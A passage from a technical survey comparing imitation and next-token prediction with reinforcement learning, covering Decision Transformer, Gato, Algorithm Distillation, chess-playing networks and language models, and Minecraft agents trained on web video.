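where β(a | s) is how often the logged agents took action a in state s. The fraction is above 1 for any action that the return R followed more often than usual. A model that asks for a high return can therefore do much better than the average of the agents it learned from.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a game, Key-to-Door. The player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, and earns a reward only by reaching the door with the key. The training logs came only from random moves, which succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while plain cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time. The same kind of loss produced a competent policy once the training data included the outcome of each run.

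### Results against offline RL and against cloning the best runs

Chen and colleagues mainly compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline RL method that estimates the value of each action and keeps the estimate low for actions missing from the log. On Atari, they trained on 500,000 steps, 1% of what an RL agent called DQN had seen while learning to play. Every test was closed-loop. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a professional games tester.

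| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all the data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer did about as well as CQL except on Qbert, where it did much worse. Each of its scores averages only three training runs, and the Breakout runs varied widely. Conditioning on return-to-go helped a lot in Breakout and modestly in Pong. In Qbert and Seaquest, plain cloning did about as well without it.

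The other main test used D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL datasets. On nine datasets of simulated robots learning to run, hop or walk, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain cloning about 48, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL may be partly due to low reported scores for CQL. For one dataset, which mixes medium and expert runs by the running robot, the 2021 comparison gave CQL 62.4, but *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 91.6. With the 2026 paper's figures, the two methods are almost level on the three datasets that mix medium and expert runs, at about 101 for the Decision Transformer and 102 for CQL.

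A simpler way to use the rewards is to sort the runs by return, discard the bad ones and clone the rest. Across eight D4RL datasets without expert runs, cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7. The Decision Transformer's individual scores average 54.9, although the paper prints 56.1, and CQL averaged 43.5. So with plentiful data, asking for a high return worked about as well as discarding the bad runs. On the small Atari datasets, discarding 90% of the data left too little to learn from, and the Decision Transformer benefited from learning from the bad runs too. Chen and colleagues add that cloning the best runs is not quite realistic, because choosing the right percentage requires testing in the environment.

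Return conditioning had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of the episode, CQL's score on one of the hopping datasets fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. CQL passes value back one step at a time, whereas a return-to-go connects each action directly to the final total.

### Luck

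Suppose a player chooses once between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble is worth 10 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.9 = −3.5 on average. A log contains 100 safe choices and 100 gambles, ten of which paid 10. A user who wants the best possible result asks the model for a return of 10. Every logged run with that return was a gamble, so the formula gives

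π(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

and the model gambles every time, losing 3.5 on average. A million more runs would only make it more certain, because the formula already describes a perfect predictor. The model has correctly learned what people who won 10 had done. It goes wrong because asking for 10 treats the win as already settled, when it still depends on chance. This is closely related to self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew the answer.

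A target of 1 would solve the problem in this example, but a modest target does not always help. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a game in which one of the gambles sometimes earns exactly 1, the same as the safe action, but averages −2.5. A third of the logged runs that earned 1 had taken this gamble. A model given a target of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and earns 1 × ⅔ − 2.5 × ⅓ ≈ −0.17 on average. In their test, the Decision Transformer's best average across the targets was −0.02, while CQL found the safe action and earned 1.

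Sometimes no target makes the model reliably choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice in which the good action has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and the bad action has a 10% chance. If the logged agents took the good action only 10% of the time, the runs that got the reward contain equal numbers of each action, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A model given a target of 1 then picks the good action half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking it would average 0.9.

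Paster and colleagues also tested a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won 57% of its games and CQL 70%. Increasing the training data from 5% of the log to all five million frames did not help the Decision Transformer. Paster and colleagues think researchers had missed the problem because the usual benchmarks, including Atari and the simulated robots, involve almost no chance. Chance plays a larger part in conversation and driving.

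### Stitching

Suppose a maze has no randomness, and the best route runs from the entrance to a junction and then right to the exit, which gives a reward of 1. Some logged runs start at the entrance, reach the junction and turn left into a dead end. Others start in a side room, reach the same junction and turn right to the exit. The log contains both halves of the best route but no run that joins them.

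No logged run from the entrance had a return of 1. If a Decision Transformer starts there and is conditioned on that return, the formula divides by P(R = 1 | entrance), which is zero, so the network has to extrapolate. Its memory makes things worse at the junction, because that memory includes the entrance, and every logged run from the entrance turned left.

A method that learns values has no such difficulty, because it works on single steps. Its estimate of an action's value is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next:

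Q(s, a) = r + max_{a'} Q(s', a')

The runs from the side room show that turning right at the junction is worth 1. Walking from the entrance to the junction earns no reward, but the best action there is worth 1, so the walk is also worth 1. The value passes from one group of runs to the other through the junction, the state they share.

Neural networks sometimes perform well in situations missing from their data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a similar layout in a simulation, with a small object moving around a wall. The Decision Transformer failed completely. A simpler network that was given only the current position and the target return did almost as well as the value-based methods. But it did so by following logged runs to a place from which other runs led to the goal. When the researchers added runs that left the start in the wrong direction, this network failed too.

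Successful runs can also be too rare to learn from, even when one contains the whole route. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and the logged agents chose correctly 10% of the time at each step, one run in ten billion succeeds. A value-based method needs only to have seen each correct step somewhere. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did much better on D4RL's mazes, where a method has to combine parts of many wandering runs to guide a simulated four-legged robot. The Decision Transformer did better on 25 human demonstrations of twirling a pen with a robotic hand, which were good but covered few situations.

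Their main theorem combines luck with the rarity of good runs. Let H be the number of steps, with at most 1 point available at each. Let ε be the chance that a step does something other than its usual result, and α the smallest probability, for any starting state, that a logged run reaches the target return. The policy falls short of its target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy reaches exactly the target score, provided that the log contains runs that reached it. With ε = 0.001 and H = 10, the policy could fall short by up to 1.2 of the 10 available points if one logged run in ten reached the target. If only one run in a hundred reached it, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the points available and so guarantees nothing. The more exceptional the target score, the more likely it is that the logged runs that reached it were lucky.

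### What the repairs add

Paster and colleagues fixed the luck problem with a method called ESPER. One network sorts the logged runs into groups, using labels that help predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict the environment's responses. ESPER then replaces each run's return with its group's average, and a Decision Transformer trains on these averages. In the example with the safe action, all the gambles would be assigned a return of −3.5, whether they won or lost, and the safe choices would be assigned 1. The highest return a user could ask for would then be 1, and asking for it would produce the safe action.

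ESPER earned the full 1 in the gambling game and won 81% of its games of 2048, more than CQL. It also scored 0.99 out of 1 at Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column. Paster and colleagues give the Decision Transformer's Connect Four score as 0.8 in their results table but as no more than 0.2 in their text. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be hard to train.

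Later repairs, several of which Wang and colleagues list, mostly rely on learned values as well. Some researchers use Q-learning to relabel the returns before training. In the maze, the step from the entrance to the junction could then be labelled with its true value of 1, even though every logged run that took it ended with 0. Others condition the policy on an action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that state, an approach also used in robotics. Others add a separate network that estimates values, or continue training with RL in the environment. A few methods don't use learned values. For instance, some vary how much history the model reads, so its input at the junction could leave out the fact that it came from the entrance.

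ESPER, which corrects for luck, fits an average of logged returns and then predicts logged actions, so all of the policy's training is prediction in the broad sense. Q-learning, which allows stitching, takes a maximum over the actions available at the next step. This estimates how well a run could have gone if the agent had acted better, which lets Q-learning value a route that nobody took. Stitching is therefore better evidence than luck that something beyond prediction is necessary, because luck is mainly a fault in the label. Even for stitching, a developer can calculate the values first, write them into the record, and train the policy with the ordinary cloning loss.

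Researchers were still using return conditioning in 2025 and 2026. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that lets a user set a separate target return for each objective. Wang and colleagues' model, SlimDT, removes the return-to-go from the sequence and mixes it into the state, which shortens the sequence by a third. On D4RL's three datasets of mixed medium and expert runs, SlimDT averages about 105, slightly above CQL's 102. But these are the tasks with almost no randomness that Paster and colleagues criticised, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the model can distinguish skill from luck.

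### Gato

A year after the Decision Transformer, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced Gato, a single network trained on many kinds of log at once. It has 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks with a real robot arm, captioning images and holding conversations. To put everything into one sequence, the program sorts each joint angle or motor force into one of 1,024 bins; words and button presses are already discrete. Gato trains with the next-token loss on text and actions only. It reads the observations but does not predict them, so it is also a policy and not a world model.

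Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is a random policy's score and 100% is the score of the expert for that task. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, though the agents that supplied its Atari data played better. These tests were closed-loop, but by default they began with a recorded demonstration of the task in Gato's context, which helped indicate what to do.

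Most of the skill in the control data came from RL. Reed and colleagues trained a specialist RL agent on each task, recorded its play as it learned, and discarded every episode that earned less than 80% of the expert's return. This filter is similar to cloning the best 10%, but stricter. Gato never received a reward, and its sequences contained none, but the agents it copied had learned from reward, and their episodes were selected by reward. Gato is therefore good evidence that one network can copy hundreds of skills by next-token prediction, but very weak evidence that prediction can produce those skills in the first place.

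Gato transferred less to new tasks than its range of training tasks might suggest. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks, though Gato's developers expected larger gains from scale. Gato also could not improve at a new task by trial and error. According to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), it still covers the widest range of decision tasks of any policy. But training such policies from scratch is expensive, so researchers have begun to build on networks already trained on images and text.

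One of these successors is GEA, described in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024). Its developers took a language model that accepts images and trained it on demonstrations from robotics, games and computer interfaces. They report that this produced a capable agent but that the data lacked variety and the agent rarely coped well with its own mistakes, as the theory of compounding error would predict. They therefore also trained it with RL in the environment, as *OmniActor* (2025) notes.

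### Learning from the record of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, gave a different explanation for why models like Gato don't improve by trial and error. They argued that the training data either records agents that are already expert, so it contains no learning, or spreads the learning over many more steps than the model can read at once. They proposed training on the whole history of an agent's learning.

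First, an ordinary RL algorithm learns each of many tasks separately, and the researchers save everything it does, from clumsy first attempts to skilled play. Then a transformer learns to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it:

L = −Σ_t log P(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

Here h_{t−1} is the history up to that point, and the important change is that it covers several episodes. Later actions in the history are better than earlier ones, so to predict them the model has to infer from the earlier results what a learner would do next. At test time the researchers freeze the model's weights and give it a new task without asking for a high return. The context starts empty and fills up with the model's own attempts.

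In a test called Dark Room, the player moves around a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps per episode. It is given its own position but not the goal's, so it can find the goal only by reaching it and receiving a reward. The Algorithm Distillation model explored, found the goal and then returned to it in later episodes. It did the same in a larger room that gives a reward only once per episode, and in a three-dimensional maze where it received only images. Another version, with an invisible key and an invisible door, had 6,561 possible tasks. The model did nearly as well as possible on them, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000.

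As a control, the researchers trained the same model with the same loss on expert runs only. In most of the environments, this model did not explore or improve. When they filled both models' contexts with the play of a half-trained agent, the expert-only model stayed at about that agent's level, while Algorithm Distillation kept improving until it was close to optimal.

An expert in one Dark Room has already learned where the goal is, so it walks straight there. Its record doesn't show what to do after an episode without reward, and a model that copies the expert's first steps in a new room is open to self-delusion. The learning histories avoid much of this problem because they begin before the agent knew where to go.

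This is one of the cleanest comparisons available between the two explanations, because only the records changed while the network and the loss stayed the same. That change determined whether the model could learn from its own experience, which strongly supports the data explanation, at least for small tasks. Context length also mattered. The model showed the first signs of improvement with a context of about one episode, and it needed a context of two to four episodes to learn close to optimally.

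Editing the training histories changed how fast the model learned. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, so that the agent appeared to improve in larger steps. The model trained on these histories learned new tasks in fewer episodes than the RL algorithm it had copied, although the RL algorithm generally reached slightly higher final scores.

The result also bears on Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning once they are in use. Algorithm Distillation's weights also stop changing, but its behaviour still improves in response to reward. The improvement lasts only as long as the relevant episodes stay in the context, which drops the oldest steps as new ones arrive. Laskin and colleagues consider this the main limitation, because most tasks of interest have episodes far longer than the 20 to 50 steps in these environments.

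### What reinforcement learning had already done

RL also produced every history that Algorithm Distillation learned from. An algorithm tried actions, received rewards and updated itself thousands of times, and the transformer copied the pattern of improvement. The expert-only model learned from the same kind of RL agents. The comparison shows that models can learn very different things from two records of RL, and that a record of the finished skill leaves out how to acquire it. Because both models learned from RL data, the comparison cannot show that prediction makes RL unnecessary.

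The same caution applies to any model that copies a demonstrator trained by RL, because trial and error has already found the good actions. A defender of the objective explanation can say that another system had already been trained to pursue reward. That is true of Gato, but it narrows the claim, because next-token prediction can evidently pass on goal-directed behaviour, including the behaviour of a learner. It is still unclear whether next-token prediction can discover such behaviour.

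Of these examples, Key-to-Door comes closest to showing that prediction can discover good actions, because its logs came from random moves. But about 3% of the random runs succeeded by accident, and the returns-to-go marked which ones, so the model did not find them itself. As tasks get longer, accidental successes soon become too rare to record, and a person or another program has to search for good actions before a model can learn to predict them.

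## Chess learned from text and chess learned from moves

Language models learn from text that includes some chess games, and researchers have also trained small networks almost entirely on chess. Both kinds of model can play whole games, so chess comes closer than most tasks to a matched comparison between learning from text and learning from actions.

Ratings make the comparison possible. The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

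E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. But ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and the same model can get ratings hundreds of points apart in different studies.

### Language models at the board

In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of chatting, so when given a list of chess moves, it produces the next one. Mathieu Acher, in *Debunking the Chessboard*, estimated its rating at about 1750, roughly the level of a good club player, although it produced illegal moves in 16% of games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating of 1755 from 181 games on Lichess, a chess website.

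OpenAI's chat models did much worse. Carlini reported in a blog post that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, but that GPT-4 couldn't get through a game without making a few illegal moves. Acher concluded that training for chat had made GPT worse at chess. But the skill had not disappeared. According to a summary by Willison (2024), the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with prompt changes that included adding three examples of valid moves.

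Little is public about the chess in these models' training text. OpenAI researchers disclosed that GPT-4's data included chess games by players rated above 1800. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have learned from a similar collection, but this is only a guess. If it did, it probably learned chess more by imitating the moves of decent players than by reading prose about chess. GPT-4 plays poorly despite having such games in its training data, which suggests that the games are not enough if the prompt looks nothing like them.

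*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models' chess results depend heavily on the format of the test. The researchers gave 44 models tools for viewing the board, listing the legal moves and making a move, and had them play an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% and forfeited 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions, though one of them, GPT-4o, drew 90% of its games. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt and left only the tool for moving, the score of one reasoning model, o4-mini, rose from 73% to 97%. The opponent was the same, so much of what looked like bad chess was difficulty with using tools.

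The top player in *ChessArena* (2025) was Maia-1100, a small network trained to predict the moves of people rated about 1100. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came second. One small language model trained for chess made illegal moves 0.2% of the time when given a list of legal moves and 30.7% of the time without one.

The newest models are much stronger. An independent leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, with 99.8% of its moves legal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating comes from only 13 games and has a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449. chessbenchllm shows models the board, the earlier moves and their own previous reasoning. A model that makes a second illegal move after a warning loses the game. Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that the best reasoning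 entry on another leaderboard in April was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1869. Neither leaderboard's ratings isolate the effect of prediction, because developers also use RL to train reasoning models.

*Game Arena* (2026) found that when language models play each other, their positions are roughly even at first, but the weaker models' positions get steadily worse as the game goes on. One would expect this if the models learned the openings from game records and then reached positions that no record contains.

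A language model can also get its chess skill from another network. QUEEN, a Princeton system described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 600 rating points. Its small language model reads the output of a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by RL from games against itself. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), QUEEN is rated 2697, the Leela network alone 2987, and the language model without that network 514. QUEEN is therefore evidence that a language model can put an engine's judgement into words, but not that text taught it chess.

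### A network that plays without searching

Conventional chess engines choose a move by examining many possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn to play well without this search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move. Labeling about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves took roughly 8,864 days of engine time.

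Their largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes the current position, predicts Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move, and plays the move with the highest prediction. Against people on Lichess, it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 over 174 games, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a full sequence of correct moves. Only 14.7% of the positions in a set of test games also appeared in the training data, and most of those were from openings, so memorisation can't explain these results.

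Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely. The surrounding program also helped the network by allowing only legal moves. When the network gave each of its five best moves at least a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice, because the network might otherwise keep switching between winning plans.

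More importantly, Stockfish's search produced the labels, so the network learned the results of completed searches, just as Gato copied agents that had already learned by RL. The network did not fully match Stockfish's strength. In the researchers' own tournament, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711.

### Three things to predict

Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, to predict three different things about the same games:

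- **The best move.** The loss is −log P(a* | s), where s is the position and a* is Stockfish's preferred move. This is behaviour cloning, but of Stockfish, not of the person who played the game.
- **The value of the position.** The network predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program tries each legal one and picks the resulting position that looks worst for the opponent.
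- **The value of each move.** The network reads a position and a possible move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. The program plays the move with the highest value.

The program sorts the values into numbered bins, so all three networks predict a single discrete item from a description of the board. The loss for values also gives some credit to neighbouring bins, but a network trained with the ordinary log loss did almost as well, solving 80.6% of puzzles compared with 82.0%.

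The table gives each network's rating relative to the best-move network in a tournament between the three:

| Target | Labels from 1 million games | Rating with the same games | Rating with 40 million labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 55 million | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | 55 million | +257 | +264 |
| Value of each move | 1.6 billion | +492 | +252 |

When trained on the same games, the network that predicts the value of each move plays far better than the other two, but it also gets about 30 times as many labels, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. When every network got 40 million labels, the two value networks played about equally well. Both still beat the best-move network by about 250 Elo points, which gives an expected score of just over 80%.

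Ruoss and colleagues think the best-move label contains less information than the values of all the moves. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. The best-move label treats the second and third as equally wrong, even though the second is nearly as good as the first and the third is far worse. They expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this.

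The networks also chose moves differently. The value networks ran once for every legal move, and the position-value version used the rules of chess to look one move ahead, while the best-move network ran only once per turn. Some of the 250 points may come from the value networks' extra computation during play.

The ablation gives some support to the explanation based on the training objective, because a different target made the same kind of network stronger with the same amount of data. But all the networks learned by prediction, without receiving a reward or playing a game during training, and the more successful targets preserved more of what Stockfish's search had found. Predicting labels can evidently teach a network the value function that Sutton wants an agent to have, if something else has already worked out the values.

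Networks may not need engine labels to play well. *CHSM8* (2026) tested recent networks that play without search. Those from DeepMind, as well as Allie 2.0 and Maia-3, rated between 2230 and 2580 against Stockfish. Maia-3 comes from a series of networks that predict human moves. Where such a network accepts a player's rating as an input, the testers set both players' ratings to 2800, which is similar to asking a Decision Transformer for a high return. These results suggest that predicting human moves can lead to master-level play if the records include strong players and the user asks the network to play like one.

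Gaps in the training records can matter a great deal. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports on a model trained on games in which a strong engine always played White. The model's rating was about 2000 as White but only 1301 overall. *CHSM8* also tested C1-4B, a language model that reasons about chess in words and had trained on chess problems but not on whole games. It drew 12 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none.

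### Better than the players it copied

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model can play chess better than the people it imitates. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers by next-token prediction on the text of Lichess games, leaving out every player rated above a fixed limit. The text included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

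The exception depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks from its predictions. If the model gives move a the probability p(a), then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

P_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves b. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches 0, the model almost always plays its most probable move.

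Suppose three weak players reach the same position, in which only one move wins. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two never make. In their combined games, the winning move appears 40% of the time and each mistake 20%. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly plays the winning move 40% of the time at temperature τ = 1, 57% at τ = 0.5, and 99.7% at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which here is the winning one because all three players sometimes find it, while each mistake comes from only one player.

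If all three players fall for the same trap 60% of the time, the mistake wins the vote. At low temperature the model always makes that mistake, and does worse than any of the players. It also won't play a brilliant move that only one player in ten would find, unless the other nine scatter their votes widely. But Zhang and colleagues prove that even one player is enough if that player usually finds the best move and otherwise errs at random.

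They also prove that low temperature is necessary in their setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. At τ = 1, the model's average result is the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's.

In the experiment, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts. Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions rather than slightly in all of them, which makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

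The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. This fits their finding that the moves people chose in the same position varied less as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. It is also possible that a small network that is not given the board position would have stopped near 1500 whatever its training data.

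So a model trained to predict moves, with no added reward, can play better than the players it learned from. But it does so by removing their errors, and Zhang and colleagues say their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### What chess cannot show

Chess results count against the strongest version of the view that language models are weak agents because they are trained to predict the next token. They are much weaker evidence about agents that do research or repair software, because a chess player sees the whole position and never has to decide which file to open or which measurement to take.

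The rules of chess also never change, so a program can try every legal move in 530 million positions and score the results. Nobody can do this for every edit a programmer might make. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network played worse after even a small change to chess. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares but keeps almost all the other rules.

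Finally, every chess game ends in a win, loss or draw. Ratings based on these results let a developer select strong players or ask a model to imitate one. Records of office work or scientific research rarely come with such a score, and people may disagree for years about whether a project succeeded.

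## Recorded screens: Minecraft, video games and desktop software

Unlike a chess score, which lists every move, a video of someone playing Minecraft or editing a spreadsheet doesn't record the key presses and mouse movements, so nobody can clone a policy from it directly. But such video is plentiful, and it shows people acting, seeing the result and correcting themselves, which is much of what text lacks according to the data explanation. It also comes mostly from people, unlike most of Gato's control data or the labels for the strongest of the chess networks.

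### Recovering the key presses

Researchers use an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions missing from web video. They pay contractors to play or work while software records the screen and every input. From these recordings, the model learns to infer each input from the frames before and after it, and it then labels web video with the inputs it infers. Finally, a policy learns to predict those inputs from past frames alone.

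This works because inferring an action after seeing what followed is much easier than predicting it beforehand. Suppose a player reaches a fork where half of all players turn left. Even with unlimited data, the best possible policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. An inverse dynamics model also sees the next few frames, where the view has swung left, so its loss is close to 0. Morin, Byeon and colleagues argue in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) that inverse dynamics models need fewer labels because the rule that connects a change on the screen to a key is usually simpler than the rule a player follows, and involves less chance.

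Morin and colleagues also show that this shortcut doesn't change what a policy ultimately learns. Let v(s' | s) be a video model that predicts the next frame s' from the current one, and h(a | s, s') an inverse dynamics model. Together they define a policy

π(a | s) = Σ_{s'} h(a | s, s') × v(s' | s)

where the sum runs over the possible next frames. At the fork, v gives each corridor a probability of 0.5 and h identifies the key that leads there, so the result is the same even split that cloning would learn. With unlimited data and a large enough network, this policy, ordinary cloning and cloning from inferred labels all recover the demonstrator's behaviour. Inverse dynamics labelling therefore adds data and leaves the cloning objective alone.

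In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much the later frames help. Their network predicted keyboard and mouse events in six games. When it saw frames only up to the moment of the action, its keyboard accuracy was 39%, and its horizontal mouse movements had a correlation of 0.11 with the player's. When the researchers shifted the frames in the training sequence to run 100 milliseconds ahead of the actions, and changed nothing else, the figures rose to 73% and 0.80.

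Inferred labels contain errors, and a single accuracy figure can hide the important ones. In the driving game Trackmania, players press the forward key about four times as often as either steering key, so a model that always predicts "forward" scores well and never steers. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this game that was 94% accurate overall. But its F1 score, which penalises both missed presses and false alarms, was 0.92 for the forward key and 0.69 for the brake. They also cite VideoAgentTrek, which labels desktop recordings and had an F1 score of 0.78 overall but 0.14 for the "press" action.

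Some players display their controller inputs on the screen, which provides another source of action labels. *NitroGen* (2026) read players' actions from these displays and trained a policy by behavior cloning on 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games.

### Minecraft from web video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI, in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used inverse dynamics labelling on a large scale in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. Their inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of contractors' play. On recordings it had not seen, it identified 90.6% of key presses and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. Far less labelled play would have been enough, since in a smaller test the cloned policy's crafting stopped improving once the inverse dynamics model was trained on about 100 hours of contractor data, which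 cost around $2,000.

The researchers searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. They removed segments that had overlays, such as a player's webcam, or showed the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. They then trained a network with 0.5 billion parameters to predict the inferred actions with the usual cloning loss. The network received no text or reward. It controlled the game as a person does, with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second, so an hour of play took 72,000 actions.

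In closed-loop tests, the cloned model cut down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. It also swam, hunted animals and built pillars under itself to climb. But it made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

Part of that gap may have arisen because some people in the videos were exploring or fighting, and users had no way to ask the model to craft. Baker and colleagues therefore trained the model further to imitate narrower sets of recordings, still without reward. Training on web videos of the first minutes of a game raised the number of crafting tables it made 2.5-fold but produced no new skills. Training on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house raised the number 213-fold, and the model also began to make wooden and stone tools. A proficient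 player needs about 2,790 actions to make stone tools. The house recordings had true action labels as well as a narrower purpose, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

The amount of video mattered too. Only models trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. Even after further training on the house recordings, only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools, though it was also about seven times larger than the others in that comparison.

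### What reward added

Baker and colleagues then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. This requires getting a long sequence of items, including an iron pickaxe, and the agents earned a reward for each one. RL training lasted about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 190,000 hours of play, nearly three times as many hours as the web video.

| Training | How far the agent got |
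|---|---|
| RL from an untrained network | Occasional sticks; never collected logs reliably |
| Cloning web video | A crafting table in some games |
| Cloning web video, then house-building | Stone tools |
| Cloning web video, then RL | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Cloning web video, then early-game video, then RL | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The untrained network failed because its random actions almost never earned a reward. Even a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row to get one log. A policy that attacked at random half the time would do this about once in 2^60 attempts, or once in a billion billion.

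The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of episodes, though they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12%. So RL took the agent to roughly human level on most of the sequence.

RL also depended on what the network had learned from cloning. During RL, the researchers penalised the agent for moving too far from the cloned policy's action probabilities. When they removed the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They think it forgot how to do later steps before it could earn a reward for them. For instance, the cloned model had been trained on videos of players smelting iron, but never got far enough in its own games to do so.

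These results are hard to explain by the data or the objective alone. Training with reward achieved almost nothing without the recordings, and cloning without reward stopped well short of diamonds. But reward both let the agent learn from its own successes and failures and gave it a goal, which the cloned model had never had. A model cloned from thousands of hours of diamond hunting might have got further without any reward, so the experiment doesn't show how far cloning can go. Dreamer 4, a later system that also learns Minecraft from recordings, adds a world model.

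RL from scratch failed, which matches Karpathy's account of Universe. But VPT's network learned useful behaviour from recorded actions without any training on language, so language pretraining is not the only way to make RL practical, at least in a game.

### Eleven million hours of desktop video

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* extended the VPT method from Minecraft to desktop software in general. The small San Francisco company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, used that model to label a corpus of 11 million hours, and then trained a policy called FDM-1 on an unspecified portion of the corpus.

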